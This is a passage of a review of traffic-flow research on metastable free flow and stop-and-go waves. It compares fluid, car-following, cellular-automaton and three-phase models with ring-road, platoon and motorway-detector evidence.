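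Helbing therefore questions whether this is the same metastability as in the fluid models. To settle this question, someone would have to check whether perturbations below a certain size tend to fade and larger ones always grow. Barlovic and colleagues stopped single cars to induce jams and report that the results fit their account, but they don't give a critical amplitude.

In the two-lane version studied in *Metastable States in Two-Lane Traffic Flow Models With Slow-To-Start Rule*, the high-flow state survived when drivers looked back before changing lanes, but a single driver who did not look was enough to destroy it.

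### Kerner's three phases

Kerner later came to doubt models like the one he had built with Konhäuser. In motorway data, he usually saw free flow first give way to slow but moving traffic, mostly at bottlenecks, and only later to stop-and-go waves. His three-phase theory calls the slow state "synchronized flow", because speeds in neighbouring lanes become similar, and calls a stop-and-go wave a "wide moving jam". The downstream edge of synchronized flow usually stays at the bottleneck, while a wide moving jam travels upstream.

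Kerner's theory has two thresholds, whereas the fluid models have one. As Helbing summarises Kerner's hypotheses, a fairly small perturbation can turn free flow into synchronized flow, but a much larger one is needed to turn it directly into a jam. Jams therefore usually grow out of synchronized flow. Kerner also assumes that steady traffic always recovers from sufficiently small perturbations, which would rule out the linearly unstable range.

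Kerner also departs from the usual fundamental diagram, in which drivers in steady traffic choose one speed for each density. In his *Three-Phase Traffic Theory and Highway Capacity*, steady synchronized flow fills a two-dimensional area of the flow-density diagram, so drivers can hold many different speeds at the same density.

Kerner attributes the first breakdown to a drop in what he calls over-acceleration. The main example is overtaking. A driver who moves to a faster lane speeds up, and so can the driver left behind. When traffic becomes too dense to change lanes easily, this kind of acceleration suddenly becomes rarer, and slow traffic sustains itself.

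### Six extra cars on a ramp

Kerner (2023), in *Physics of Automated-Driving Vehicular Traffic*, applied the theory to a road with no human drivers. The simulated road has two lanes and an on-ramp, and every car has the same hand-designed adaptive cruise control:

acceleration = K₁ (h − vT) + K₂ (v_ahead − v)

Here h is the headway, v the speed and T the desired time gap of 1 second. With K₁ = 0.3, a line of these cars is string stable if K₂ is above 0.85, and Kerner chose 0.9.

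Traffic flowed freely with 2,571 cars per hour in each lane and 720 on the ramp. After half an hour, Kerner raised the ramp flow by 180 cars per hour for two minutes, or six extra cars. Congestion formed and stayed after the ramp flow returned to its old value. Its front remained at the ramp while its tail kept moving upstream.

A drop in lane changes explains why. Before the pulse, about 6.1 cars a minute moved from the ramp-side lane to the other lane. Afterwards only 2.8 did, because the average time gap had shrunk from 1.175 seconds to about 1 second and fewer gaps were long enough to enter. Cars that couldn't change lanes had to stay behind slow merging traffic.

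Kerner found that congestion could be triggered in this way at ramp flows from 650 to 726 cars per hour. Above 726, congestion appeared without a pulse. It took 51 minutes to appear at 729 cars per hour and 5 minutes at 780. On a single-lane road, where nobody can overtake, the metastable range was only about 5 cars per hour wide.

The six-car pulse is less alarming than it sounds because the road was already almost full. At 120 km/h, with a 1-second time gap and 7.5 metres of road per car, a lane can carry at most 2,939 cars per hour. The simulated road was carrying 2,931 per lane downstream of the ramp, or 99.7 per cent of that limit, so the pulse briefly pushed it over. When Kerner added a rule against moving out in front of much faster cars, congestion could persist over a much wider range of flows, including at 94 per cent of the limit, although he used a pulse of 18 cars there.

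The result still shows a gap in ordinary controller tests. These cars pass the linear string-stability test, but a pulse at the ramp caused lasting congestion, as it also did when Kerner lowered K₂ to 0.75 so that they failed the test. A test on a single line of cars leaves out the merging and lane changes that caused this breakdown.

Kerner also produced a wide moving jam directly from free flow, using a pulse of 40 cars on an otherwise empty ramp. This fits his claim that a jam needs a larger perturbation to form directly, but the comparison is rough because the main-road flow and some of the rules differed between the runs.

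### The dispute over the third phase

According to *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* (2022), Schönhof and Helbing objected that Kerner's classification of traffic states is poorly defined, only qualitative and not general. Treiber and colleagues instead tried to produce Kerner's patterns without his theory.

The main test was the "pinch effect", in which slow, fairly even traffic near a bottleneck develops small waves that grow as they move upstream, some of them into wide jams. Treiber and colleagues reproduced it with a fluid-like model and with the intelligent driver model. In both models, drivers have one steady speed at each density. To get the effect, they had to choose constants that make traffic metastable at maximum flow and include some irregularity at the ramp. In the fluid-like model, variations of 20 cars per hour in the ramp flow were enough.

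Kerner replied in *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks* (2010) that his critics had analysed their measurements incorrectly. He denied that real data show the boomerang effect, a direct change from free flow to a jam. He also rejected the uniform, very dense congestion that their models produce at strong bottlenecks, and any explanation that relies on it.

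On the second point, Treiber and colleagues partly agree that the evidence is unclear. In very dense traffic, waves can be about as short as the time window earlier studies used to smooth their data, so the smoothing may make real waves look like even flow. *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* calls the research on phases inconclusive.

Since simpler models reproduce the pinch effect, seeing it on a motorway doesn't establish a third phase. But the dispute is mostly about what traffic breaks down into, rather than whether a threshold exists. Treiber and colleagues also cite evidence that real traffic is metastable near maximum flow, and that disturbances at ramps are large enough to break it down.

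### Waves from noise alone

In the accounts so far, congestion can outlast whatever started it. Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics*, describe waves that need a continuing cause. Their drivers follow the adaptive time gap model. The time gap is the headway divided by the driver's own speed, and drivers steadily correct it towards a desired value T. The resulting rule is

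acceleration = (v/h) [(h − Tv)/τ + (v_ahead − v)]

where τ, 5 seconds in the simulations, sets how slowly they correct.

This model passes the linear test of the previous section for any values of its constants. The test requires b² − c² ≥ 2a. Here a = 1/(Tτ), b = 1/τ + 1/T and c = 1/T, so the left side exceeds the right by 1/τ², which is always positive. The simulated traffic also returned to smooth flow from any starting arrangement, including a full stop-and-go wave, so it is not metastable in the sense used here.

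Korbmacher and colleagues then put 22 cars on a 231-metre ring and added a random error to each driver's reading of the headway. The average headway was 7.5 metres and the speed about 30 km/h. The standard deviation of the error decided the outcome:

| Error in measured headway | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.6 m (35% of the average headway) | Smooth flow |
| About 2.7 m | Strongest waves |
| Above about 4.5 m | No stop-and-go waves |

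When waves appeared, the average speed fell by about 15 per cent. If the noise stopped, they died out.

Errors probably don't cancel because the rule responds more strongly to a gap reading that is too short than to one that is too long. Suppose a driver at 30 km/h is 7.5 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, with T = 0.9 seconds. A reading that is 2.6 metres too short makes the driver brake at 0.9 m/s², but one that is 2.6 metres too long makes the driver accelerate at only 0.4 m/s². Random errors therefore produce a bias towards braking. Ehrhardt and Tordeux (2024), in *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models*, found that a constant bias of this kind can make the same model linearly unstable even without noise.

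They also found that differences between drivers can do so. If half the drivers respond 50 per cent more strongly than normal and the other half 50 per cent less strongly, the constants of Korbmacher and colleagues no longer satisfy the stability condition that Ehrhardt and Tordeux derive, because the weak responders reduce stability more than the strong responders increase it.

It is less clear that measurement errors cause waves on real roads. The simulation draws a new error every hundredth of a second, so over a second the 2.6-metre errors average out to about 0.26 metres. Real errors last longer. When Korbmacher and colleagues used errors that persist for about 5 seconds, waves appeared only when the errors' standard deviation exceeded roughly 10 metres, which is more than the headway itself. No driver or working sensor misjudges the distance to a car 7.5 metres ahead by that much. But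 they got similar waves from noise in the acceleration or in the speed difference, so headway errors need not be the only source.

Their remedy is to multiply the acceleration by a factor A and add a constant B. With errors of 2.8 metres, either A = 1.2 or B = 0.2 m/s² alone was enough to remove the waves. With both, traffic stayed smooth even under much stronger noise.

Each change has a drawback. A large A makes acceleration uncomfortable, and a positive B makes cars follow more closely. On the simulated ring, B = 0.2 m/s² would shorten the steady time gap from 0.9 to 0.8 seconds, and by more at lower speeds. The remedy also failed in preliminary simulations with a reaction delay, which every real driver and vehicle has.

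### An observation that would separate the theories

In all these theories, smooth traffic is weak evidence that a jam won't form. Free flow can look steady for an hour even when a single disturbance would make it break down. Except in the noise model, congestion also outlasts its trigger.

To tell the theories apart, researchers could have a driver brake by a set amount in otherwise steady traffic, repeat the run many times, and then increase the amount.

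| Account | What starts the breakdown | Expected result of repeated braking |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid-like and car-following models | A perturbation above the critical amplitude | Nearly always recovery below one depth of braking, nearly always a jam above it |
| Slow-to-start automata | A chance run of slowdowns that stops a car | Mixed results at the same depth, and sometimes a jam with no deliberate braking |
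| Three-phase theory | A sudden drop in overtaking, usually at a bottleneck | Slow traffic that stays at the bottleneck after moderate braking, a direct jam only after much harder braking |
| Noise in a stable model | Continuing random errors | Recovery from braking of any depth if the errors are small |

Real drivers differ and make mistakes, so even a sharp threshold would look somewhat blurred. The first two rows would be hard to distinguish without many runs at each depth.

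Settling the dispute between Kerner and his critics requires a different observation, of the few kilometres downstream of a busy ramp just before traffic breaks down. If the boomerang effect is real, a small slowdown should pass the ramp, drift downstream, deepen and return as a jam. If Kerner is right, slow traffic should appear at the ramp itself and develop waves later. Treiber and colleagues note that detectors on most German motorways with regular jams are 1 to 3 km apart, about the same as the length of many waves, so a small slowdown could grow and turn back upstream between two detectors. Recordings of every car's path would show which happens.

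## Has the threshold been seen in experiments with real cars?

In most experiments with real cars, researchers put cars on a circular track, asked the drivers to keep a steady speed, and waited for a jam. Testing the threshold requires deliberate braking, which these experiments didn't include. A 2025 test with three cars did, and it gives the most direct evidence that braking slightly harder can cause a lasting wave where traffic would otherwise have recovered.

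### Twenty-two cars on a ring

In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) tested whether a jam can form without a ramp, a tunnel or a hill. They had 22 drivers circle a flat 230-metre track at about 30 km/h. The cars started almost evenly spaced, with about 10.5 metres of road each. The drivers' only instructions were to follow the car ahead safely and try to hold their speed.

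Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in headway appeared and grew until several cars had to stop briefly. The resulting jam held about five cars and moved backward at roughly 20 km/h, as motorway jams do, while the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. A jam also formed with 23 cars.

The experiment showed that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but it did not test for a critical amplitude. Sugiyama and colleagues used the optimal velocity model to choose a density at which free flow should be unstable, and they attributed the jam to that instability, writing that "even a tiny fluctuation grows". In their account, whether a jam forms depends on the density of traffic, not the size of the perturbation.

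The same team's more detailed data may show metastable flow. In *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*, Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues report that no jam formed with 20 cars, but jams formed within several minutes to ten minutes with 22 and 23 cars. The run with 22 cars went through three stages. At first, speeds were low and uneven, and dense patches formed and dissolved. Then all the cars drove fast and at nearly the same speed, although their headways differed. The team labelled this stage "metastable". A dense patch that appeared during this stage grew into the jam.

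Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, report that the jam began roughly ten minutes into the experiment. The fast, even flow was only a temporary stage within that time, and their plot of the 22-car run shows all three stages within 250 seconds. The ten-minute figure is uncertain, because Sugiyama (2014), in *Jam formation and collective motions of self-driven particles*, gives five minutes for a run with 22 cars.

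The order of the stages is better evidence of metastability than the delay. In unstable traffic, the early unevenness should have kept growing. Instead it faded, and the jam grew later from a new dense patch. Nakayama and colleagues suggest that a jam can form only from a dense stretch of a certain length, and they link this to simulations in which short jams disappear. That would amount to a critical size, but they infer it mainly from one run. The drivers may also have changed their behaviour with practice, which could explain why the flow became more even. The team mentions practice as one possible reason why top speeds differed between the two runs.

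### Why a late jam is weak evidence

A wait of several minutes could mean that the traffic was metastable and a large enough disturbance took that long to occur, or that the traffic was unstable and a small disturbance took that long to grow. For example, if a speed difference of 0.1 m/s doubles every minute, it stays below 1 m/s for the first three minutes, when an observer could easily miss it. It reaches 8 m/s, about the speed of the cars on the ring, after a little more than six minutes.

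Dufour, Nicolas and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic*, argue that the delays in ring experiments are too irregular for this explanation. Waves took from one to several minutes to appear, and did not always appear at a given density. But the delay in unstable traffic also depends on how uneven the flow is at the start. In the example above, an initial difference ten times smaller would postpone the jam by 3.3 minutes, so variable starting conditions could explain much of the variation in delays. They are a weaker explanation for why some runs at the same density never jammed.

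Dufour and colleagues also show that stop-and-go waves can appear after irregular delays without a single large disturbance. They simulated 22 cars on Sugiyama's ring with the same linearly stable model as Korbmacher and colleagues, but put the random noise in the cars' acceleration. Above a certain noise level, smooth flow abruptly turned into stop-and-go waves after long and very variable waits. When the cars started in a jam, the wave survived at noise levels too low to create one from smooth flow. Dufour and colleagues conclude that large-scale observations are not enough to identify the mechanism, and they plan virtual reality experiments that vary each possible mechanism separately.

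Deliberate braking removes much of this ambiguity. If the same cars at the same density recover from light braking but jam at once after harder braking, the harder braking is the obvious cause. When a jam starts without deliberate braking, nobody knows which disturbance caused it or how large a disturbance the traffic had already recovered from.

### Nineteen sessions in a baseball stadium

If traffic is metastable at some density, repeated runs at that density should sometimes flow and sometimes jam. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues looked for this in the Nagoya Dome, an indoor stadium, in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013). They laid out a 314-metre ring on the concrete floor and tracked the cars with a laser scanner at its centre. Over two days, 52 students took turns driving identical small cars in 19 sessions, with 10 to 40 cars on the ring and a target speed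 of 30 km/h.

Tadaki (2016), in *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows*, later examined how speeds in the sessions at intermediate density changed from minute to minute. The second day's sessions went as follows:

| Cars on the ring | Cars per km | Sessions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80 | 1 | Smooth flow throughout |
| 28 | 89 | 2 | In one, a jam dissolved and a new one formed; in the other, nearly free flow with faint slow patches |
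| 30 | 96 | 2 | In one, stop-and-go traffic; in the other, a jam dissolved, free flow returned and a new jam began |
| 32 | 102 | 2 | Jams of slow-moving cars |
| 34 | 108 | 3 | Jams of slow-moving cars in two, stop-and-go traffic in one |

With 28 or 30 cars, traffic could therefore be either free or jammed at the same density. Tadaki and colleagues report this as the sign of metastability. The result also roughly fits the lower metastable range, about 26 to 28 cars, in Huang and Hu's simulation of a ring of this size.

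However, the jams at these densities dissolved on their own, whereas a jam in metastable traffic should last. The early jams may have been left over from the start of the session, when the first driver went slowly until all the cars had entered the ring. Ordinary variation in driving may then have been enough to move so few cars between the two states. Nobody braked on purpose, so the sessions provide no measurement of the critical amplitude.

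The drivers' caution also mattered. Tadaki and colleagues excluded five first-day sessions from their main analysis because the drivers were extremely cautious. In those sessions, speeds did not become more variable as density rose, even with 30 and 35 cars on the ring. The next day, 30 cars produced stop-and-go traffic. The same number of cars on the same track can therefore give different results depending on how cautious the drivers are, and people who know they are being watched may not drive as they would on a commute.

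Tadaki and colleagues place the boundary between free and jammed flow at 80 to 90 cars per kilometre. They consider this consistent with the 25 per kilometre seen on a Japanese expressway, because traffic there is three times as fast and so needs three times the spacing. But car length does not increase with speed. Tripling only the gaps between cars gives a boundary of 33 to 39 cars per kilometre, which is further from the expressway figure.

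### A ring on a straight road

Cars on a physical ring have to go slowly. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a ring 90 metres around would subject them to a sideways acceleration of 43.5 m/s², more than four times gravity. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicle Experiments on Virtual Rings*, reached that speed by driving three cars in a line on a straight road, with an automated car leading two human drivers. The last car broadcast its position and speed ten times a second, and the automated car followed it as if the last car were 90 metres further forward, and so ahead of the automated car.

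This closes the loop, so when the last driver brakes, the automated car brakes too, then the middle driver behind it, then the last driver again. With cars 5 metres long, the three headways always add up to 75 metres. If each human driver keeps a headway of 20 metres, the automated car has a headway of 35 metres to the imaginary car in front.

The controller is hand-designed and has the same form as the driver model in the second section, with driver B's constants (α = 0.4 and β = 0.5 per second). Its desired speed rises linearly from zero at a headway of 5 metres to 30 m/s at a longer headway, called the free-flow headway, which Szaksz and colleagues varied. A shorter free-flow headway makes the automated car follow more closely and change its speed more for each metre of change in headway.

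The last driver tapped the brake twice in each of the four plotted runs. The gains below are for an oscillation that repeats every eight seconds. They come from the formula for small perturbations with a delay of 0.6 seconds, the value in the team's model.

| Free-flow headway | Desired-speed slope V′ (per second) | Automated car's gain | Result of the two taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 0.6 | 0.87 | Both died out, the second more slowly |
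| 42.5 m | 0.8 | 1.05 | The first died out; a slightly harder one started lasting oscillations |
| 35 m | 1.0 | 1.24 | Both started oscillations |
| 35 m, also responding to the second car ahead | 1.0 | not comparable | Both died out |

The run at 42.5 metres has the pattern that defines metastable traffic. The first tap came 10 seconds into the plotted record, and the cars returned to steady driving. The second came at 35 seconds, and the cars were still speeding up and slowing down about every eight seconds when the record ended roughly a minute later. At 35 metres, smaller taps were enough to start this oscillation, although the cars sometimes returned to smooth flow on their own.

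The experiment demonstrates a threshold but does not measure it, because Szaksz and colleagues plot the speeds without stating how much each tap lowered them. The comparison at 42.5 metres also relies on a single pair of taps. If every tap had an even chance of starting oscillations regardless of its size, a recovery followed by a lasting oscillation would still occur one time in four. Five light taps whose disturbances all died out and five harder ones that all started oscillations would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The steady change in the results from 55 to 42.5 to 35 metres makes luck a less likely explanation, but it shows the effect of the controller's setting more clearly than the effect of the tap's size.

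The experiment supports the existence of metastable traffic with real drivers, but it doesn't show that a car can pass the linear test and still take part in a lasting wave. The automated car would fail that test on its own at both 42.5 and 35 metres, because its gains give α + 2β = 1.4 and the test requires 1.6 and 2.0 respectively. An engineer who checked the car for string stability would therefore have rejected both settings before the drive. The group still recovered from the lighter tap at 42.5 metres, probably because the human drivers damped what the automated car amplified.

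To remove the oscillations, Szaksz and colleagues made the automated car respond to the middle car as well, which on the virtual ring is two places ahead. They kept the total response to speed differences at 0.5, but split it into 0.2 for the nearer car and 0.3 for the middle car. The disturbances from both taps then died out, and the automated car kept a shorter headway than it had in the stable run at 55 metres. This agrees with the benefit Molnar and Orosz found in simulation.

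The experiment also used only three cars, and the model did not match it closely, giving oscillations of about 12 seconds instead of the measured eight, and of a different size. In a calculation for six cars, with slightly different constants for the human drivers, almost all the settings that passed the linear test left traffic metastable. A longer line may therefore be easier to push into a wave than the three cars in the experiment were.

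### Behind a leader who holds a steady speed

*Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on an open road, where a perturbation passes to new drivers instead of returning to the same ones as it does on a ring. The team sent a line of 25 cars along a 3.2-km stretch of avenue in Hefei, China, and recorded every car's position and speed ten times a second. The leader held a constant speed, using cruise control at 45 km/h and above. The other drivers followed as they normally would, but could not overtake.

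The leader's speed hardly varied, but the speeds of the cars behind fluctuated, and the fluctuations grew towards the back. When the leader drove at moderate speed, the speeds of the rear cars fluctuated by more than 20 km/h. When the leader drove at 15 km/h, some of the rear cars occasionally stopped, and at 7 km/h they had to stop from time to time. A line of human drivers can therefore build up a large perturbation without anyone braking hard at the front. In the simulations of the second section, a single driver had to slow down by 20 to 35 km/h to start a jam, although from a much higher speed.

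Jiang and colleagues found that the variation in speed grew along the line of cars at a steady rate when the leader was slow and at a decreasing rate when the leader was faster. This was surprising because the variation would grow faster and faster along the line if every driver had the same gain above 1. Four standard car-following models, including the optimal velocity model and the intelligent driver model, also gave accelerating growth.

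*On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) offers a simple explanation. Each driver copies the speed of the car ahead and adds a random variation of their own. These independent variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of speed grows with the square root of the number of cars. If each driver's own variation has a standard deviation of 1 km/h, the total reaches 3.5 km/h at the twelfth follower and 4.9 km/h at the twenty-fourth. If each driver instead amplified the speed variation of the car ahead by a factor of 1.1 and added none of their own, a standard deviation of 1 km/h at the first follower would grow to 2.9 km/h at the twelfth and 9 km/h at the twenty-fourth.

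*The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity* (2017) simulates a platoon experiment to test possible causes of the growing oscillations one at a time. String instability alone produced growth of the wrong shape, but random noise in the acceleration came close to the measured growth. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016) extends the finding to acceleration, fuel consumption and emissions.

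These results suggest that drivers' own variation contributes much of what looks like amplification, at least over 25 cars. They don't refute a critical amplitude, because nobody in the line braked by a set amount. According to *Stability analysis of stochastic second-order macroscopic continuum models and numerical simulations* (2022), later experiments by Jiang's team found a critical speed below which traffic is unstable. The team described the onset of instability as probabilistic, with random disturbances competing against drivers' tendency to match the speed of the car ahead. If so, the same tap on the brake would start a jam only some of the time.

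Varying headways may also blur the threshold. In the Hefei data analysed in *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2015), the second car's spacing to the leader varied between 30 and 60 metres in one run at about 51 km/h, but stayed below 25 metres in another at 56 km/h. In the simulations by Molnar and Orosz, the critical amplitude was much lower when the cars started closer together. If real headways vary this much at nearly the same speed, a line of cars may recover from a slowdown at one moment and jam after the same slowdown a minute later.

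The road was too short to test fast traffic. At 55 km/h, steady driving lasted only about two minutes, so Jiang and colleagues analysed only the runs at 50 km/h or less. The line of 25 cars may also have been too short to show jams that would form much further back in a longer line at the same speed. Jiang and colleagues fitted a model in which each driver's preferred time gap changes at random between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, and used it to simulate 600 cars. Traffic was quite stable behind a leader at 65 km/h, but at lower speeds jams formed more often and closer to the leader.

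### What a single lane leaves out

In all these experiments, each driver stayed in one lane and followed the same car throughout. The experiments therefore cannot test Kerner's account of breakdown, which depends on a sudden drop in overtaking, and they leave out the disturbances that merging cars cause at a ramp.

Lane changes could raise or lower the critical amplitude. A driver who cuts into a gap shortens the headway of the car behind and may force it to brake, which would make a jam easier to start. When a driver leaves a slowing lane, the car behind gets more room, and the perturbation may end there. Drivers on the ring in Sugiyama's experiment could not change lanes. But the jams were so small that one slow driver was enough to dissolve one in the 23-car run, as Nakayama and colleagues report, though it soon formed again. Later teams dissolved jams on purpose with an automated car.

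## What starts stop-and-go waves on real motorways?

A motorway jam may grow from a fluctuation too small for anyone to notice, or it may follow a lane change, a merging lorry or a hill. A car that brakes slightly too hard could start a wave almost anywhere if small fluctuations are enough, but the same braking is harmless on most of the road if jams need a sizeable disturbance at a bottleneck.

Some studies examine how free flow breaks down into slow traffic, while others examine how waves form in traffic that is already slow. The concept of metastable free flow is about the breakdown, but most of the evidence about lane changes comes from traffic that is already slow.

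### Queues that start at ramps

Kerner and Rehborn reported in 1997 that free traffic on a German motorway broke down at random and then stayed congested. In *Possible explanations of phase transitions in highway traffic* (1999), Daganzo, Cassidy and Bertini argued that bottlenecks could explain all of those breakdowns.

They compared the German data with data from a merge on Toronto's Queen Elizabeth Way on the morning of 3 May 1995, which they describe as typical of several days there. For each detector they plotted the running total of vehicles, shifted by the free-flow travel time between detectors. The curves coincide while traffic flows freely and separate when vehicles start to pile up between two detectors. The curves separated at about 6:29, first at the merge and then further upstream. Speeds at the German merge had changed in much the same way.

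Daganzo and colleagues suspect that one German jam, which had looked spontaneous because it began away from any merge, formed because too many drivers wanted to leave at an exit. The jam began beside the exit, and speeds were lowest in the lanes nearest to it. This explanation remains an inference, because the published data didn't include the flow on the exit ramp. On Interstate 880 in California, however, they found a queue from an exit that had spread across all the regular lanes.

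Metastable traffic also needs a trigger, so finding one doesn't rule out metastability. The disagreement is over why congestion lasts. Daganzo and colleagues saw no queue that sustained itself away from a bottleneck, and they note that queues behind stalled cars always clear once the car is gone.

### Lane changes in slow traffic

Ahn and Cassidy measured traffic upstream of bottlenecks and found that waves formed when drivers squeezed in from neighbouring lanes (*Freeway traffic oscillations and vehicle lane-change maneuvers*, 2007). Ahn had described the mechanism in an earlier talk on two congested motorway sections (*Formation and Spatial Evolution of Traffic Oscillations*, 2006). When a driver enters a short gap, the drivers behind have to brake, and further lane changes enlarge the wave as it travels upstream. Ahn found no wave that had formed or grown through car-following alone, but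 did not rule out the possibility, because waves also occur on single-lane roads.

*Freeway Traffic Oscillations* reports similar results from several days of observation. Waves arose only in queues. In moderately dense traffic, new waves formed near ramps and correlated strongly with lane changing. In a very dense queue behind an incident, drivers changed lanes just as often near the ramps, but this pattern was weaker. Lane changes therefore seem to start waves only where traffic amplifies the disturbances they cause.

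*Calibration and validation of models describing the spatiotemporal evolution of congested traffic* (2010) supports this reading. In about 30 jams on the German A5, perturbations generally grew as they moved through congested traffic, except at very low speeds behind strong bottlenecks. Huang and Hu judged from car trajectories on US-101 in California that waves develop mostly within a lane, though a sudden lane change may start them.

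Waves in slow traffic often start when a driver brakes for someone cutting in. Whether the disturbance fades depends on how hard that driver brakes and how the next few drivers respond.

### Capacity drop, hysteresis and chance

For the 12.5 minutes just before the Toronto queue formed, traffic passed the merge at 6,970 vehicles per hour. After it formed, the average was 6,470, or 7 per cent less. This loss is called the capacity drop. It is much smaller than the loss of about a third that Helbing gives for cars leaving a standing jam, probably because cars in a merge queue seldom start from a standstill.

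Metastable traffic should show a capacity drop. If 6,700 vehicles per hour arrive, they all get through while the road is clear, but once a queue exists, it grows. However, Daganzo and colleagues treat the higher figure of 6,970 vehicles per hour as a brief excess over the road's true capacity. They also note that the flow out of the queue sometimes returned to that level for several minutes. If the road cannot sustain that flow, free flow at that level would have ended whether or not anyone braked.

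Hysteresis, the dependence of traffic on its own history, is just as ambiguous. Metastability implies it, but Daganzo and colleagues show that Newell's 1962 theory also produces it, as loops in the flow-density diagram, without spontaneous breakdown. Newell's theory assumes only that drivers keep different spacings when slowing down than when speeding up.

Breakdown also has an element of chance. Kerner, Koller and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow*, estimated its probability at two bottlenecks on the three-lane A5, using 56 days of data for an on-ramp and 89 for an exit. They divided the number of breakdowns at each level of flow by the number of 15-minute readings at that level, and fitted the curve

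P = 1 / (1 + exp[(q₅₀ − q)/s])

Here q is the flow over all three lanes, q₅₀ is the flow at which breakdown has an even chance, and s sets how gradually the risk rises. The fitted values give these flows, in vehicles per hour:

| Chance of breakdown | On-ramp (q₅₀ = 6,800, s = 456) | Exit (q₅₀ = 6,600, s = 643) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,800 | 5,200 |
| 50% | 6,800 | 6,600 |
| 90% | 7,800 | 8,000 |

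Metastability predicts a gradual rise, because the critical amplitude falls as flow increases, so more of the random disturbances exceed it. But pooling the days would give a similar curve if each day had its own sharp limit, depending on the weather and the number of lorries. The probabilities are also too high for an ordinary day, because Kerner and colleagues used only days on which traffic broke down.

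### Why detectors can't settle the dispute

Jost and Nagel showed in *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models* that a single constant can determine whether a model produces spontaneous breakdown. They simulated cars on a ring with no ramps or hills. Each driver goes as fast as is safe, minus a random amount whose size is set by the constant. With this noise set to 1.0, cars at intermediate densities gathered into one large jam, and traffic flowed freely on the rest of the ring. At 1.5, small jams were scattered around the whole ring and no large one formed. More randomness removed the breakdown, much as a gas above its critical temperature never condenses. An observer could still mistake one of the small jams for a breakdown.

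Data from a fixed detector can mislead in the same way. As morning traffic builds up, a detector a few kilometres upstream of a bottleneck records rising flow at high speed, and this flow can exceed the bottleneck's capacity. A queue then forms at the bottleneck, out of the detector's range. When the queue reaches the detector, density jumps and flow falls to the bottleneck's capacity. The record looks like a sudden collapse of free flow at the detector, although the only change there was the queue's arrival. According to Jost and Nagel, the edge of the queue can take up to 20 minutes to pass, which also fills in the points between the two branches of the flow-density diagram.

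Better evidence would be a jam with free traffic both upstream and downstream, and with fewer cars leaving than arriving, because a downstream queue can't explain such a jam. Jost and Nagel found three published data sets that point to a jam of this kind, and in two of them the jam also stayed compact as it moved. These jams favour models in which congestion sustains itself, but they don't show how small the original disturbance was.

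### Opposite findings from one motorway

Schönhof and Helbing's *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling* examines about 245 breakdowns over 165 days on 30 km of the A5 near Frankfurt. It reports that the boomerang effect, in which a small slowdown returns as a jam, occurred "rather frequently". Some of its examples occurred near kilometre 485, more than 3 km from the nearest intersection.

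Kerner and colleagues studied more than 160 breakdowns at ramps on German motorways, including the same part of the A5, and saw none begin between bottlenecks. In most cases, a cluster of lorries set off the breakdown. The cluster moved at 85 to 88 km/h, and cars pulling out to pass it crowded the left lane and slowed down. Such clusters could travel many kilometres without causing a breakdown. On 15 April 1996, several passed an on-ramp between 6:00 and 6:38, and traffic broke down at 6:39, when another arrived.

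The same braking by one car is more likely to start a jam beside a busy ramp than a few kilometres away, because traffic at the ramp is already disturbed. Each merging car makes the driver behind it slow down, and the next car merges before traffic has recovered. Kerner and colleagues found a lasting region of lower speed at each ramp, even in free flow. A passing cluster lowers the speed there further.

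The data processing may explain part of the disagreement. Schönhof and Helbing smoothed their one-minute readings along the directions in which they expected disturbances to travel. This makes faint disturbances easier to see but could also merge unrelated ones. They show one case that is visible without smoothing over distance, so the effect is unlikely to be only an artefact.

The time such jams need to form also limits how often they occur. *Non-linear Dynamics, Emergent Behaviors and Controlled Expansions* (2015) reports that in simulations of a closed ring, even moderately large perturbations took more than an hour to come back as a jam. On the A5, the longest stretches without ramps are about 10 km, and a small slowdown drifting at 80 km/h crosses one in seven and a half minutes. Unless the slowdown grows quickly, it will reach a ramp before it becomes a jam, and an observer will then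 attribute the jam to the ramp.

### What the cameras above I-24 record

The American camera system I-24 MOTION follows individual cars over a longer distance than earlier systems did. Its 276 cameras, on 40 poles, cover 6.75 km of a motorway near Nashville with four to five lanes in each direction (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *I-24 MOTION*). About 150,000 vehicles a day use the road.

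Ji and colleagues counted waves on six weekday mornings in late 2022. They treated each connected stretch of time and road with speeds below 15 mph (24 km/h) as one wave, and found between 36 and 166 per lane each morning, with the most on the slowest morning and the fewest on the fastest. The count depends heavily on the speed threshold. In the left lane on the slowest morning, it fell from 160 at 8 km/h to 105 at 24 km/h and 29 at 56 km/h, because neighbouring waves merge as the threshold rises.

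Many of these waves are short, so a driver meets far fewer. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) covers nine weeks of mornings in 2024. In one example, a car went through eight stop-and-go cycles in 6.3 km, or one every minute and a half. On days with light waves, drivers typically met one or two. Waves were about ten times as closely spaced in ring experiments, where a single jam on a 230-metre track amounts to more than four per kilometre.

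The waves also widened as they travelled. At the 24 km/h limit, the edge where drivers slow down moved upstream 0.9 to 1.8 km/h faster than the edge where they speed up again, depending on the lane. A wave crosses the site in about 20 minutes, so it widens by 300 to 600 metres on the way.

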